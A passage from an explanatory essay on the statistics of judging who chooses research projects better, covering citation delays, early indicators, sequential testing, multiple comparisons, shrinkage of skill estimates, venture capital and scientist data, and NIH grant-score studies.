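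Leaving out recent picks helps. If we compare only picks of the same age, B pulls ahead once the picks are about 12 years old. But we can work out that age only because we know both delays, which we would have to guess for real choosers.

Some evidence suggests that bold work is recognized late. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes earlier studies, which found that papers combining existing ideas in new ways may not get many more citations at first but are more likely to become highly cited in the long run. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) similarly argues that any fixed period for counting citations puts ideas that catch on slowly at a disadvantage.

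Patent citations show the opposite pattern. According to *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020), clinical research papers take 10.5 years to receive their first patent citation, while basic research papers take less time. Novel papers also receive theirs sooner than other papers do, perhaps because they cover less crowded topics and so have less competition for inventors' attention. These lags are measured only for papers that a patent eventually cited, so they don't show how many novel papers inventors have overlooked so far. Still, we can't assume that novel work always takes longer to be recognized, because the delay may depend on whether we look for citations from other scientists or from inventors.

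The years of follow-up needed may also depend on the kind of discovery. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) compares Nobel Prizes for things scientists observed before they understood them with prizes for things scientists described in theory before anyone observed them. The Nobel committee took more than twice as long to reward discoveries in which the observation came first. A chooser who likes open-ended exploration could therefore look worse for years than one who likes testing predictions, even if both choose equally well.

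### How long recognition takes

A well-known model of how papers collect citations comes from Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*. In the model, papers that already have many citations attract more, every paper's novelty fades with age, and papers differ in "fitness", meaning how strongly other researchers respond to them. Together these give

**citations by time t = 30 × (exp(fitness × Φ) − 1)**

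where Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages. Two further numbers, which differ between papers, set how soon and how gradually it rises. The eventual total depends only on fitness.

Because fitness is in an exponent in the formula, the most cited papers take longer to collect a given share of their citations, even if they are otherwise like other papers. Wang and colleagues estimated a fitness of 2.87 for one paper, which implies about 500 eventual citations. If the model's unit of time is a day, as the other estimates for this paper suggest, then by the formula it would have 6 or 7% of those citations after two years, 23% after five and 46% after ten. A paper with the same timing but a fitness of 0.5 would end with about 19 citations and would have 48% of them after five years. Early counts therefore understate the eventual gap between a breakthrough and an ordinary paper.

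Wang and colleagues also used each paper's first five years of citations to forecast its total at year 30. For papers that the Physical Review journals published in the 1960s, 93.5% of the totals fell within the forecast range. A method could be this accurate and still miss every breakthrough, because the 6.5% of papers outside the range is more than three times B's breakthrough rate. Early and late citations were correlated for most papers, but the correlation did not hold for the most cited ones. The model also can't account for work that suddenly becomes widely cited after decades, as Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks did after about 40 years.

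Researchers call such papers "sleeping beauties". Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its peak year, then measured how far its citations stayed below the line. The 15 most extreme papers slept for 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. They include Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, which took off in 2002, and a 1958 paper on making graphitic oxide, which took off in 2007.

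These are the most extreme papers in a huge collection, and nearly 90% of all papers had already passed their peak and declined sharply. But Ke and colleagues found that papers fall along a continuous range, with no clear gap between sleeping beauties and the rest. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) cites their finding that the top 0.1% of papers show a clear pattern of delayed recognition, about ten times the share in an earlier estimate. That share, one paper in a thousand, is a tenth of A's breakthrough rate.

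A paper can be noticed long before its citations surge. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete appears on the list with an awakening in 1994, yet Niels Bohr published a reply to it within months. It is also unclear how much credit a chooser deserves for backing a sleeping beauty. About 80% of the top cases got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines, often for purposes a chooser could hardly have foreseen, so backing one looks more like luck than judgment.

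The exponential delay in the table probably understates the longest waits. It implies that a breakthrough still unrecognized after 30 years has the same chance of recognition in the next year as a new one. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep falls as the sleep gets longer, following a power law. Some breakthroughs would therefore be recognized long after the exponential model predicts that nearly all of them would have been.

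Prizes are slow too, and getting slower. Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured the time from discovery to prize.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

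Becattini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that major discoveries are becoming rarer. They also consider the opposite, that there are now more of them than the committees can reward, in which case part of the lag is time discoveries spend waiting while others are rewarded.

Averaged over the three fields, the delays since 1985 roughly match a fixed wait of seven years followed by an exponentially distributed wait that averages 21 years. With these delays, a test with 500 picks a year per chooser would take about 22 years. This assumes that 1% of A's picks and 2% of B's deserve a Nobel Prize, rates far higher than is realistic.

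### Early indicators

Instead of waiting, we could use an early indicator, which is a measure available soon, such as citations in the first two years or ratings by experts. Suppose the indicator has a correlation of r with the eventual payoff, and that a chooser's advantage shows up in it only in that proportion. If B's picks are better by d standard deviations of payoff, they score higher by r × d standard deviations on the indicator. The standard formula then gives

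**n = 15.7 / (r × d)²**

The number of picks therefore rises by a factor of 1/r², which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5 and 11 for a correlation of 0.3.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many picks the choosers make. The table assumes that the better chooser has an advantage of a fifth of a standard deviation, that the indicator is ready after two years, and that payoffs take 20 years.

| Measure | Picks per chooser | Years at 100 picks a year | Years at 1,000 picks a year |
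|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual payoff | 390 | 24 | 20 |
| Indicator, correlation 0.5 | 1,570 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Indicator, correlation 0.3 | 4,360 | 46 | 6.4 |

A large funder gains a lot from even a weak indicator, but a small committee that relies on one can take longer to get an answer than if it had waited for a stronger one.

The same factor applies roughly to counts of breakthroughs. Suppose an indicator flags half of eventual breakthroughs and 1% of other projects. It flags 1.5% of A's picks and 2% of B's, so a doubled hit rate looks like an increase of a third. The test then needs about 11,100 picks per chooser instead of 2,300. Most of that increase comes from the false flags, because ordinary projects far outnumber breakthroughs.

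The assumption that the advantage carries over in proportion could easily be wrong. A correlation across all projects may arise almost entirely because the indicator separates poor projects from decent ones. The indicator would then show little of the advantage of a chooser who is good at finding breakthroughs. An indicator can even move in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues estimate that papers in the biology journal *Cell* became more influential between 1996 and 2005, as their eventual citations rose from 366 to 573. Yet the journal's impact factor, which counts only recent citations, fell from 38.7 to about 30 in the decade after 1998, because the papers were taking longer to collect their citations. The typical time rose from 2.4 years to 4.

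Indicators get worse once choosers try to score well on them, even if nobody cheats. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 across all available projects, and both choosers pick only from the top 1% by indicator. These projects average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the indicator but only 1.3 in payoff. They also have similar scores, so the indicator is a poor guide to which of them are best. Among these projects the correlation falls to 0.18, and 1/r² rises from 4 to 32.

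Choosers who deliberately optimize for the indicator can outrank choosers whose picks pay off more. We can split the indicator into a part that reflects payoff and a part that doesn't, such as how fashionable the topic is. If the indicator's correlation with payoff is 0.5, a chooser whose picks are one standard deviation better in payoff scores 0.5 standard deviations higher on the indicator, while one whose picks are one standard deviation more fashionable scores 0.87 higher. After 117 picks each, a test on the indicator has an 80% chance of finding the fashionable chooser significantly better, even though that chooser's picks pay off no better than average. AI judges trained on citations have the same weakness, since choosers can learn what scores well with them.

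It therefore makes sense to keep checking an indicator against eventual results, using picks made after choosers knew about it. An old correlation is weak evidence of how well the indicator works now that people have a reason to raise it. But those checks take as long as the follow-up the indicator was meant to replace.

### Testing as results arrive

Another way to save time is to check the record as it grows and stop once the answer is clear. If done carelessly, this produces many false alarms. Suppose two choosers are equally good and we run an ordinary test at the 5% level at evenly spaced points. The chance of at least one "significant" result is 8% with two tests, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. It approaches 100% as the number of tests grows without limit.

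One correction is to use a stricter significance level at every look at the data. With ten looks, a level of about 1.1% each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Another is to require overwhelming evidence at the early looks and less at later ones, which makes the final test almost as easy to pass as if it were the only one.

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in the 1940s that allows a look after every observation. It keeps a running ratio of how likely the record is if B is twice as good to how likely it is if the choosers are equally good. In the running example it works like this:

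- The ratio starts at 1. Each breakthrough by B multiplies it by 4/3, because B's chance of having it is 2/3 under one hypothesis and 1/2 under the other.
- Each breakthrough by A multiplies it by 2/3.
- If the ratio reaches 32, which is 80% divided by 2.5%, we conclude that B is better.
- If it falls to about 0.2, which is 20% divided by 97.5%, we stop without finding that B is better.

B could win with 13 breakthroughs in a row. On average, Wald's test takes about 43 breakthroughs if B is twice as good and 25 if the choosers are equal, or slightly more in practice because the ratio moves in jumps. The fixed test takes 68 in both cases. To make Wald's test two-sided, we would run a second one alongside it to test whether A is better. Running both takes somewhat longer when the choosers are equal.

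These savings are fairly typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) proved in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that when both kinds of error have the same probability, Wald's test saves between 36% and 75% of observations on average. It saves 41% at 80% power and 51% at 95%. Savings near 75% require extremely low error rates, and even a 70% saving requires a rate of about 2 in 10 million. An individual sequential test can still run longer than the fixed-length one.

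The saving could also be used to get stronger evidence. Pramanik, Johnson and Bhattacharya (2018), in *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, found that a sequential test at the 0.5% level needs about as many observations on average as a fixed-sample test at the 5% level. Stronger evidence might be the better use of the saving when the claim is that one person or AI system chooses research better than another.

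The wait for follow-up reduces the time saved by needing fewer breakthroughs. With 500 picks a year and an average delay of five years, it takes about 6.5 years to see 43 breakthroughs and 8.6 to see 68, so needing 36% fewer breakthroughs saves only about 25% of the time. In 6.5 years each chooser also makes about 3,250 picks, more than the fixed test would need if there were no delay.

Sequential tests are also more prone to the bias against late-maturing work, because they are designed to stop early. In the example where B's breakthroughs take 20 years and A's take five, the early record is almost the same as if A were twice as good. With 5,000 picks a year each, a two-sided version of Wald's test would usually end within about three years, with A identified as the better chooser. Requiring a minimum follow-up for every pick would protect against this but would lose much of the time saved.

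### When the work takes hours

AI has recently made one part of the wait very short in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and report that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Those 4,000 problems equal nearly a year of picks in the bottom row of the first table.

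Checking proofs has become faster too. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reports that AI agents took 11 days in September to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

Suppose that carrying out a project takes three years on average and recognizing its value takes seven. With 500 picks a year per chooser, a test of who chooses better takes about 12.5 years. Making the work instant would shorten the test only to 9.8 years. Most of the benefit would come from making more picks, since 5,000 a year would bring it down to 2.7 years.

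That assumes people can judge ten times as many results just as quickly, which seems doubtful. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians still have to read, criticize and absorb a result before it becomes part of shared knowledge, and that human attention is strictly limited. If readers could assess only 500 of each chooser's results a year, in no particular order, making 5,000 picks wouldn't help, because the test would take at least 4.5 years however fast the proofs arrived.

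Results on famous problems can be judged quickly. Within four days of the release, Leech and colleagues had rated individual results for significance, originality and whether they enabled further work. One result was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie. They called its significance unprecedented if true, and follow-up work already existed. But mathematicians had agreed that this question was important long before anyone answered it. Choosing such a problem takes little judgment, so the results that are recognized most quickly are the weakest evidence of a chooser's skill.

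Even that rating may not last. By late November, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed the Riemann hypothesis itself among the problems solved with AI's help. The hypothesis places all the zeros in question on a single line, so it implies what the October result says about the zeta function. The October paper's lasting value now depends mostly on whether its methods prove useful elsewhere, which will take longer to learn.

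AI might speed up this part as well. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects new uses to follow if and when mathematicians understand the ideas in all 372 results, and mentions that AI models could be left to understand and apply them instead. Brune and van Erven want people to remain responsible for judging what a result is worth. If AI models did make those judgments, the judgments would be another early indicator that someone would still have to check against what the results eventually led to.

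The standard for a breakthrough may also change during the follow-up period. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that the relative merits of different kinds of mathematical work are changing rapidly. A few years ago, "solves a well-known open problem" would have been a reasonable threshold. The October release met it on about 9% of the problems tried. A relative threshold would last better, although someone would still have to judge which results meet it.

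## Telling skill from luck among many choosers

Every test so far has compared two choosers named in advance. People more often look over many records and then ask whether the chooser with the best one is really better. But if enough people choose, some will have excellent records by luck alone.

### The best of a thousand records

Suppose 1,000 choosers make 100 picks each, and all have a 1% hit rate. They average one breakthrough each, and about 366 of them find none. Yet the best record contains five breakthroughs 55% of the time and six 35% of the time. For a chooser named in advance, five or more would be strong evidence of a hit rate above 1%, because a chooser with a 1% hit rate does that well only about once in 290 tries. But among 1,000 such choosers, three or four will typically do that well by luck.

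The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of choosers tested. The table shows how this raises the number of choices needed to detect a hit rate of 2% when each chooser is compared with a reference chooser whose rate is 1%.

| Choosers tested | Significance level for each | Picks needed, compared with one test | Picks per chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
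| 1 | 5% | 1 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.9 times | 4,400 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2.4 times | 5,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3.1 times | 7,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 5.1 times | 11,700 |

The amount of evidence needed rises slowly with the number of choosers, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so fast. It is often harder to know how many choosers to count. Someone who asks whether a famous scientist has unusual judgment has in effect picked that scientist from everyone who might have become famous instead. A company that reports the best of 20 versions of an AI model should correct for all 20, including the 19 it dropped.

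It takes fewer picks to use the first records only to find a candidate, and then test that candidate on new picks. The second test involves one chooser named in advance, so it needs no correction. If all 1,000 choosers are equally good, the candidate's next 100 picks will contain one breakthrough on average, like anyone else's.

Retesting doesn't have to add a second long wait, because the picks that the winner made while we waited for the first results count as fresh, provided nobody used their results to select the winner. Suppose each chooser makes 100 picks a year and payoffs take ten years to show. With the correction for 1,000 choosers, the test takes 81 years, made up of 71 years of picks and the ten-year wait. If we instead select the winner on the first year's picks and test that chooser on the next 23 years' picks, we have an answer after 34 years.

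But the first round may select the wrong chooser. If 100 of the 1,000 choosers have a hit rate of 2% and the rest 1%, the chooser with the best record after 100 picks each has the higher rate about 76% of the time. If only 10 have the higher rate, this falls to 17%. We could instead carry forward the ten choosers with the best records, but correcting for ten tests takes 1.7 times as many fresh picks.

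### Skill share and reliability

With many choosers, we can also estimate how much they differ in skill and use that to judge each record. The skill share, s, is the fraction of the variance in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between choosers. If we set the variance of a single outcome to 1, skill contributes s and luck contributes 1 − s.

- Averaging n independent outcomes leaves the contribution of skill at s, because each chooser's skill is the same every time.
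- It reduces the contribution of luck to (1 − s)/n.
- The reliability of the average is the fraction of its variance that comes from skill, or s divided by the sum of the two.

This simplifies to

**reliability = ns / (1 + (n − 1)s)**

Reliability reaches one half when n is (1 − s)/s, and 80% with four times as many outcomes.

Suppose choosers' true hit rates average 1% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, which puts B's rate of 2% two standard deviations above average. The skill share is then 0.005² divided by 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.0025. A record reaches a reliability of one half after 395 picks. Its reliability is 0.05 after 20 picks and 0.20 after 100.

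The best estimate of a chooser's rate lies between the record and the group's average, and reliability determines how close to each:

**estimate = group average + reliability × (record − group average)**

Statisticians call this shrinkage. A chooser with five breakthroughs in 100 picks has an observed rate of 5% but an estimated rate of 1.8%. For the two choosers at the start, with 20 picks each, the estimates are 1.2% for the one with a breakthrough and 0.95% for the one without.

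Shrinkage can also change the ranking when records differ in length. A chooser with one breakthrough in 20 picks has an observed rate of 5%, higher than the 3% of a chooser with 15 in 500. After shrinkage, the estimates are 1.2% for the first chooser and 2.1% for the second.

These estimates need no further correction for the number of choosers. If all 1,000 are equally good, the skill share is zero and everyone's estimate is 1%, whatever their record. But the estimates are reliable only if the assumed distribution of skill is about right. If one chooser in 1,000 is extraordinary and the rest are alike, shrinkage will make that chooser's estimate too low until their record is very long.

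### Measuring skill in a group

We estimate the skill share by comparing the variation in records with the variation that chance alone would produce. *The fair reward problem* reports that writers have used this comparison to place sports, investing and gambling on a scale from pure luck to pure skill.

Korteweg and Sorensen imagine 60 investment firms that each make two investments, where half of all the investments succeed. If the firms are equally good, about 15 will have no successes, 30 will have one and 15 will have two. Suppose we see 20 of each instead. In a much larger sample with the same proportions, chance could not explain why so many firms had no successes or two, so the firms must differ in skill.

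In this example, firms' success rates could be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes the skill share one third. A firm with two successes out of two then has an estimated success rate of 75% and a 70% chance of truly being in the best third. Two investments per firm are enough to measure the spread of skill across the industry, but they leave a lot of doubt about any one firm. The raw records exaggerate the differences between firms because their variance is twice that of the true success rates.

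The same approach works for rare breakthroughs. With the skill share of 0.0025 above, the number of breakthroughs in 100 picks has a variance of 1.24, which is 25% higher than the 0.99 we would see if everyone were equally good. With 1,000 choosers, chance alone would typically move the variance by less than 5%, so we could easily show that some choosers are better than others, but we would still have little idea which ones.

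### Private equity funds

Korteweg and Sorensen applied this reasoning to 1,924 private equity funds that 831 firms raised between 1969 and 2001 and had since wound up. Of these, 842 were venture capital funds, and the median venture firm had run only one. They measured each fund's outcome as the logarithm of the factor by which investors' money would have grown over ten years at the fund's annual return, after fees.

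They split the variance of this outcome into three parts. For venture capital, the total of 6.93 consisted of

- 0.24 from lasting differences between firms, which affect all of a firm's funds equally;
- 0.68 from good and bad years at a firm, which affect every fund it is running at the time;
- 6.02 from luck particular to each fund.

Overlapping funds partly repeat each other's results because they share good and bad years. Korteweg and Sorensen separated this effect from lasting skill by comparing pairs of funds with different overlaps. Each extra year of overlap makes two funds' results more alike, and any resemblance that would remain with no overlap is due to lasting differences. At the average overlap of 5.8 years, shared years account for 62% of the resemblance between a venture firm's funds. Checking only whether one good fund follows another would count that 62% as skill.

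The lasting part of the variance produces the gap of 7 to 8 percentage points a year mentioned earlier. For venture capital, this part is only 3.5% of the total variance, so a firm would need about 28 funds for its record to reach a reliability of one half. At one new fund every three years, that would take over 80 years.

The skill share depends a lot on the kind of fund and the measure of success. The figures below adjust for differences between funds' starting years, which raises the venture share to 0.051.

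| Funds | Skill share | Funds needed for a reliability of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, early-stage | 0.023 | 42 |
| Venture capital, all | 0.051 | 19 |
| Venture capital, late-stage | 0.141 | 6 |
| Buyouts of established companies | 0.141 | 6 |
| Other, mostly real estate and funds of funds | 0.208 | 4 |
| Venture capital, all, by money returned ÷ money invested | 0.154 | 5 or 6 |

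Early-stage venture capital probably resembles choosing research most closely, and it has the lowest skill share. But the last row shows that all these numbers can depend on how returns are measured. Annual returns can be extreme when a fund pays investors back quickly, and using the total money returned instead triples the skill share for the same kind of fund.

Korteweg and Sorensen also simulated firms whose true skill was in the top quartile, and calculated the probability an investor could assign to that after seeing the firms' results. For venture firms, the average probability was 37% after five funds, compared with 25% for a guess. After 50 funds, far more than any firm in the data had run, it was only 53%. For buyout firms, it was 47% after five funds.

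They describe these figures as the chance that a firm with a top-quartile record has top-quartile skill, which is a slightly different quantity. If luck followed a bell curve and the skill share were 0.051, that chance would be about 46% after five funds and 72% after 50. By either measure, an investor who backs the firms with the best five-fund records will be wrong about most of them.

These firms also help run the companies they buy, so their results don't reflect choosing alone. *Measuring Institutional Investors’ Skill from Their Investments in Private Equity* (Cavagnaro, Sensoy and colleagues, 2016) studies pension funds, endowments and other institutions that invest in private equity funds. Their results come closer to isolating choosing, because these investors mostly just pick the funds. The sample covers 630 investors and 12,043 investments.

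Cavagnaro and colleagues reassigned funds to investors at random many times and found that average results varied more across the real investors than under random assignment. They estimated that an investor one standard deviation better at choosing earns about 3 percentage points more a year, or 5 points in venture capital.

Better access could also explain this, since the most successful firms turn many investors away. Cavagnaro and colleagues repeated the test on firms' first funds, which generally accept anyone willing to invest. The investors' results still varied more than chance alone would produce. This is some of the best evidence that people can differ in how well they choose, even when luck causes most of the variation in outcomes. But the average investor in the sample had made 19 such choices, and many scientists never start that many projects.

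### Scientific careers

Studies of scientists' citations have found much larger skill shares. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues examined 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. Scientists tended to produce their most cited paper in the first 20 years, but differences in how many papers they wrote each year fully explained this.

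If luck were all that mattered, every paper would be a draw from the same distribution, and some physicists were too consistent for that. Sinatra and colleagues proposed a model in which

**citations after ten years = Q × p**

where Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is a random number for each paper. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum of a lasting part and a luck part. The variances were 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p, so luck accounts for 82% of the variance and the skill share is 0.18. A record then reaches a reliability of one half after four or five papers, and 80% after about 18.

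*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same model to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields, as well as to film, music and books. Among the scientific fields it singles out, luck's share ranged from 52% in theoretical computer science to 56% in space science and astronomy. With skill making up the rest, one or two papers would be enough for a reliability of one half.

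Differences in who was studied may explain part of the gap between 82% and these lower figures. The 2,887 physicists had all survived two decades of competition, which probably removed many people with low Q. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, trace this argument to the organization theorist James March, who pointed out in 1977 that repeated selection leaves people who are all very good and hard to tell apart. A skill share therefore describes a particular group, and the share among all working scientists is a poor guide to the share among finalists for a major prize.

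The gap between science and venture capital is harder to explain. Korteweg and Sorensen also used logarithms, so logarithms don't account for it. One likely reason is that investors' returns are measured after fees, so a skilled firm that charges more will look less skilled. Another is that the Q model has no equivalent of the correction for overlapping funds. If a physicist writes ten papers on one lucky discovery, the model treats them as ten independent draws and attributes much of their shared success to Q.

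Q also reflects much besides choosing problems well. A physicist in a large subfield may get more citations on every paper because more people are there to cite it. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference to Q, but they say they don't know how much it reflects education, institution or subfield.

Carrying out projects well matters too. *The fair reward problem* recounts an argument by the physicist William Shockley that research output depends on many separate abilities multiplied together. Someone who is 50% better at each of ten tasks will produce about 58 times as much. If choosing the problem is one of the ten, it explains only a tenth of that advantage on a logarithmic scale.

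The Q model treats the choice of project as luck. In the model, each scientist picks a project of random potential, p, and multiplies that potential by a factor Q. A scientist who reliably picked projects with twice the potential would get double the Q, so Q doesn't separate good choosing from good execution. The high skill share is evidence of lasting differences between scientists, but it gives at most an upper limit on how much of the variance comes from their choices.

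### From logarithms to payoffs

A skill share on a logarithmic scale also makes skill look more important than it is for the payoffs themselves, because logarithms shrink the largest successes. If payoffs are lognormal with log-spread σ, and s is the skill share of their logarithms, then

**skill share of payoffs = (exp(sσ²) − 1) / (exp(σ²) − 1)**

| Log-spread of all payoffs | Skill share of payoffs if s = 0.18 | If s = 0.5 |
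|---|---|---|
| 1.07 (citations of the physicists' papers) | 11% | 36% |
| 2 | 2% | 12% |
| 2.5 | 0.4% | 4% |

At a log-spread of 2.5, which matches the German patents, the skill share in money would be only 4% even if skill and luck contributed equally to the logarithms. A chooser's average payoff would then take 23 picks to reach a reliability of one half.

Logarithms are still better for comparing people who take similar risks. But a funder who hears that skill accounts for half of scientific success shouldn't expect it to explain half of the variation in what projects are worth.

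### Reputation as a rival explanation

Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, argues that differences like those in Q can arise without any talent. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced identical misprints through reference lists and concluded that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers. If authors are more likely to copy citations to well-known scientists, early luck will raise the citations of all of a scientist's papers.

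Simkin simulated 1,000 equally able scientists with 25 papers each. The papers first received citations at random. Later authors copied those citations, with a probability that rose with the logarithm of the cited scientist's total. A tenth of citations were self-citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If each paper's success were independent, that would happen in about 0.2% of simulations.

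Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues calculated the luck-only model's predictions. With the error corrected, that model fits the data less badly than it first seemed to, but the Q model still fits better.

The copying model is good evidence that stable differences in citations can arise without differences in ability, but weaker evidence that they actually do. Simkin's simulated scientists publish all their papers at once, so the simulation doesn't show whether reputation could reproduce a whole career. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, Sinatra and colleagues found that for 95%, Q differed between the first and second halves of the career by no more than expected from chance. If reputation explained most of the differences in citations, one might expect Q to rise as scientists became better known.

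Simkin notes that only 6 of 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, are on a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists. The list therefore leaves out most of the winners, but it includes 27% of them and only 0.9% of all mathematicians, so citations must have some relation to merit.

### When the best record is a bad sign

With ordinary shrinkage, a better record always means a higher estimate of skill, as long as the records are equally long. The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu argued in 2012 that this can fail for the very best records. Liu and Tsay explain that success often leads to more success, as when a popular song gets more airplay. When the strength of this feedback varies more than people's abilities do, the most extreme results come mainly from people of fairly ordinary ability for whom strong feedback multiplied early luck.

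For example, suppose skill has a standard deviation of 1 in every field. Half of all choosers work in calm fields, where luck also has a standard deviation of 1, and half work in volatile fields, where luck has a standard deviation of 5. A record 2.5 above average could easily come from either kind of field, and the expected skill behind it is 0.63 above average. A record 5 above average almost certainly comes from a volatile field, where it is unremarkable, and the expected skill behind it is only 0.22 above average.

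The reversal disappears if we know which kind of field each chooser works in. A record of 5 then implies an expected skill of 2.5 in a calm field and 0.19 in a volatile one. This is a reason to estimate a separate skill share for each field, and to be wary of comparing choosers across fields where attention builds up in different ways.

Liu and Tsay report an analysis of 8,297 acts in the US Billboard chart from 1980 to 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single peaked between 40th and 45th on average. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best expected follow-up. This fits the argument, though record companies may also behave differently after a huge hit, for example by rushing out the next single.

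Deliberate risk-taking has an effect similar to the one Denrell and Liu describe, though their argument doesn't depend on it. In a 1991 model by March, the winner of a large enough competition is likely to be whoever has the most variable results, almost regardless of their average. A funder who always rewards the best record will therefore tend to reward boldness. Bold choosers are sometimes better, as in the earlier example where boldness raised the expected payoff, but coming first is not good evidence that a chooser is better.

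*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that repeatedly dropping the worst performers can raise the survivors' average skill at first but later lower it, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. This is another reason to judge finalists on new picks.

### Whether grant reviewers can predict success

Grant review committees make enough picks for researchers to test the committees' judgment directly. The largest data set covers more than 130,000 project grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Reviewers gave each application a percentile score, where lower is better. An initial analysis found that better scores were associated with more citations, even among applicants with similar publication records, institutions and experience. A score one standard deviation worse predicted about 15% fewer citations.

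In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall reanalyzed the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better, since NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Among these, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If we took one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score just 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

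The two analyses agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Fang and colleagues estimated that grants got 9.6 more citations for each percentile point by which their scores were better. A grant at the 2nd percentile would be expected to get about 150 more citations than one at the 18th, in a sample where half the grants got fewer than 128. This average difference is large, and it explains little of the variation only because individual grants vary so much. Some of the difference may be spurious. Fang and colleagues point out that funded grants' scores improved over the years while papers in general were collecting more citations.

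A correlation this weak still makes such scores hard to use as an early indicator. It is about 0.09, so by the earlier formula a test based on scores would need about 130 times as many picks as one based on citations. The correlation is probably higher across all applications, including the poor ones that reviewers reject, but nobody can observe what unfunded projects would have produced with the money.

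Small studies of reviewers can easily miss a relationship this weak. Fang and colleagues cite a study of just over 400 grants that found no correlation between scores and publications. If the true correlation were 0.09, a study of that size would detect it only about 40% of the time. A study of 1,492 grants also found no correlation, but it would have had about a 93% chance of detecting one of 0.09, so its result is harder to dismiss.

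These studies test whether reviewers as a group can rank projects and don't compare one committee with another. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could have reviewers identify the top fifth of applications and then draw lots among them. The projects funded by lot would also provide a baseline for judging a committee's choices.

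## Scoring a whole portfolio

Grant reviewers usually judge one proposal at a time. Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, describes the standard procedure: a panel scores each proposal, and the agency funds them from the top down until the money runs out. But the agency ends up with a portfolio, and its risk depends on how the projects' outcomes are related. We could therefore give a chooser one score for all their picks together. There are at least three such scores:

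- the total payoff per unit of cost, which is what all the picks yielded divided by what they all cost;
- the number of breakthroughs;
- whether there was at least one breakthrough.

### The case for portfolio scores

The main argument for scoring a whole portfolio is that a funder cares about the total. Suppose safe projects succeed 60% of the time and are worth 1 when they do, while risky projects succeed 2% of the time and are worth 100. A risky pick is worth over three times as much on average, but someone who checks picks one by one will almost always see a failure. Over 100 picks, the safe portfolio yields about 60. The risky portfolio has an 87% chance of at least one success, which is enough to put it ahead.

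Judging picks one at a time also encourages hindsight. In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a project on gene targeting, which they thought very unlikely to work. He put most of his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel Prize for the results in 2007. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) opens with this story, which makes the reviewers look foolish. But 99 similar projects might have failed, and people don't retell those stories. To judge the reviewers, we would need to know what happened to all the projects they recommended and all the ones they advised against.

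Buzzacchi doubts the common claim that funders would take more risks if they thought in portfolios. A funder avoids risky projects because it dislikes risk, and a risk-averse funder that thought in portfolios might choose projects whose risks offset one another. Riskier research projects also don't necessarily have higher expected payoffs.

A portfolio's results will also tend to fall short of what reviewers predicted, even if their predictions were unbiased. Buzzacchi, citing work by Vilkkumaa and colleagues, explains that this happens because the proposals reviewers overrate are the most likely to be funded. It is therefore fairer to compare a portfolio with another portfolio than with the results promised in its own proposals.

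### Adding up picks doesn't add evidence

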